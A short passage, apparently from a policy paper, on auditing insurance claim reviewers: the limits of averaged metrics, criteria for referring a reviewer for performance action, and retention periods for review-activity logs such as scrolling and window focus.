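These limits have drawbacks, since monthly averages can hide one reviewer who approves everything, and a department of six can't report on groups of ten without combining several teams. Audit also can't be completely separate from performance management, because an insurer that learns that files have gone unread for months has to protect its claimants. The insurer should state in advance what would justify a referral, such as repeated failures on seeded cases that the reviewer can't explain, and should never refer anyone based on review time alone.

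The insurer could delete records of scrolling and changes of window focus a year after the decision, provided that the time for complaints has passed, and keep for longer the total review time and the record of which documents were opened. It must not delete anything relevant to a complaint or an expected lawsuit. A Colorado business should also check whether the state's Act requires it to keep these events. Nobody can recalculate active time with a different idle limit after the events are deleted, so the insurer should first calculate it with several limits and store the results.
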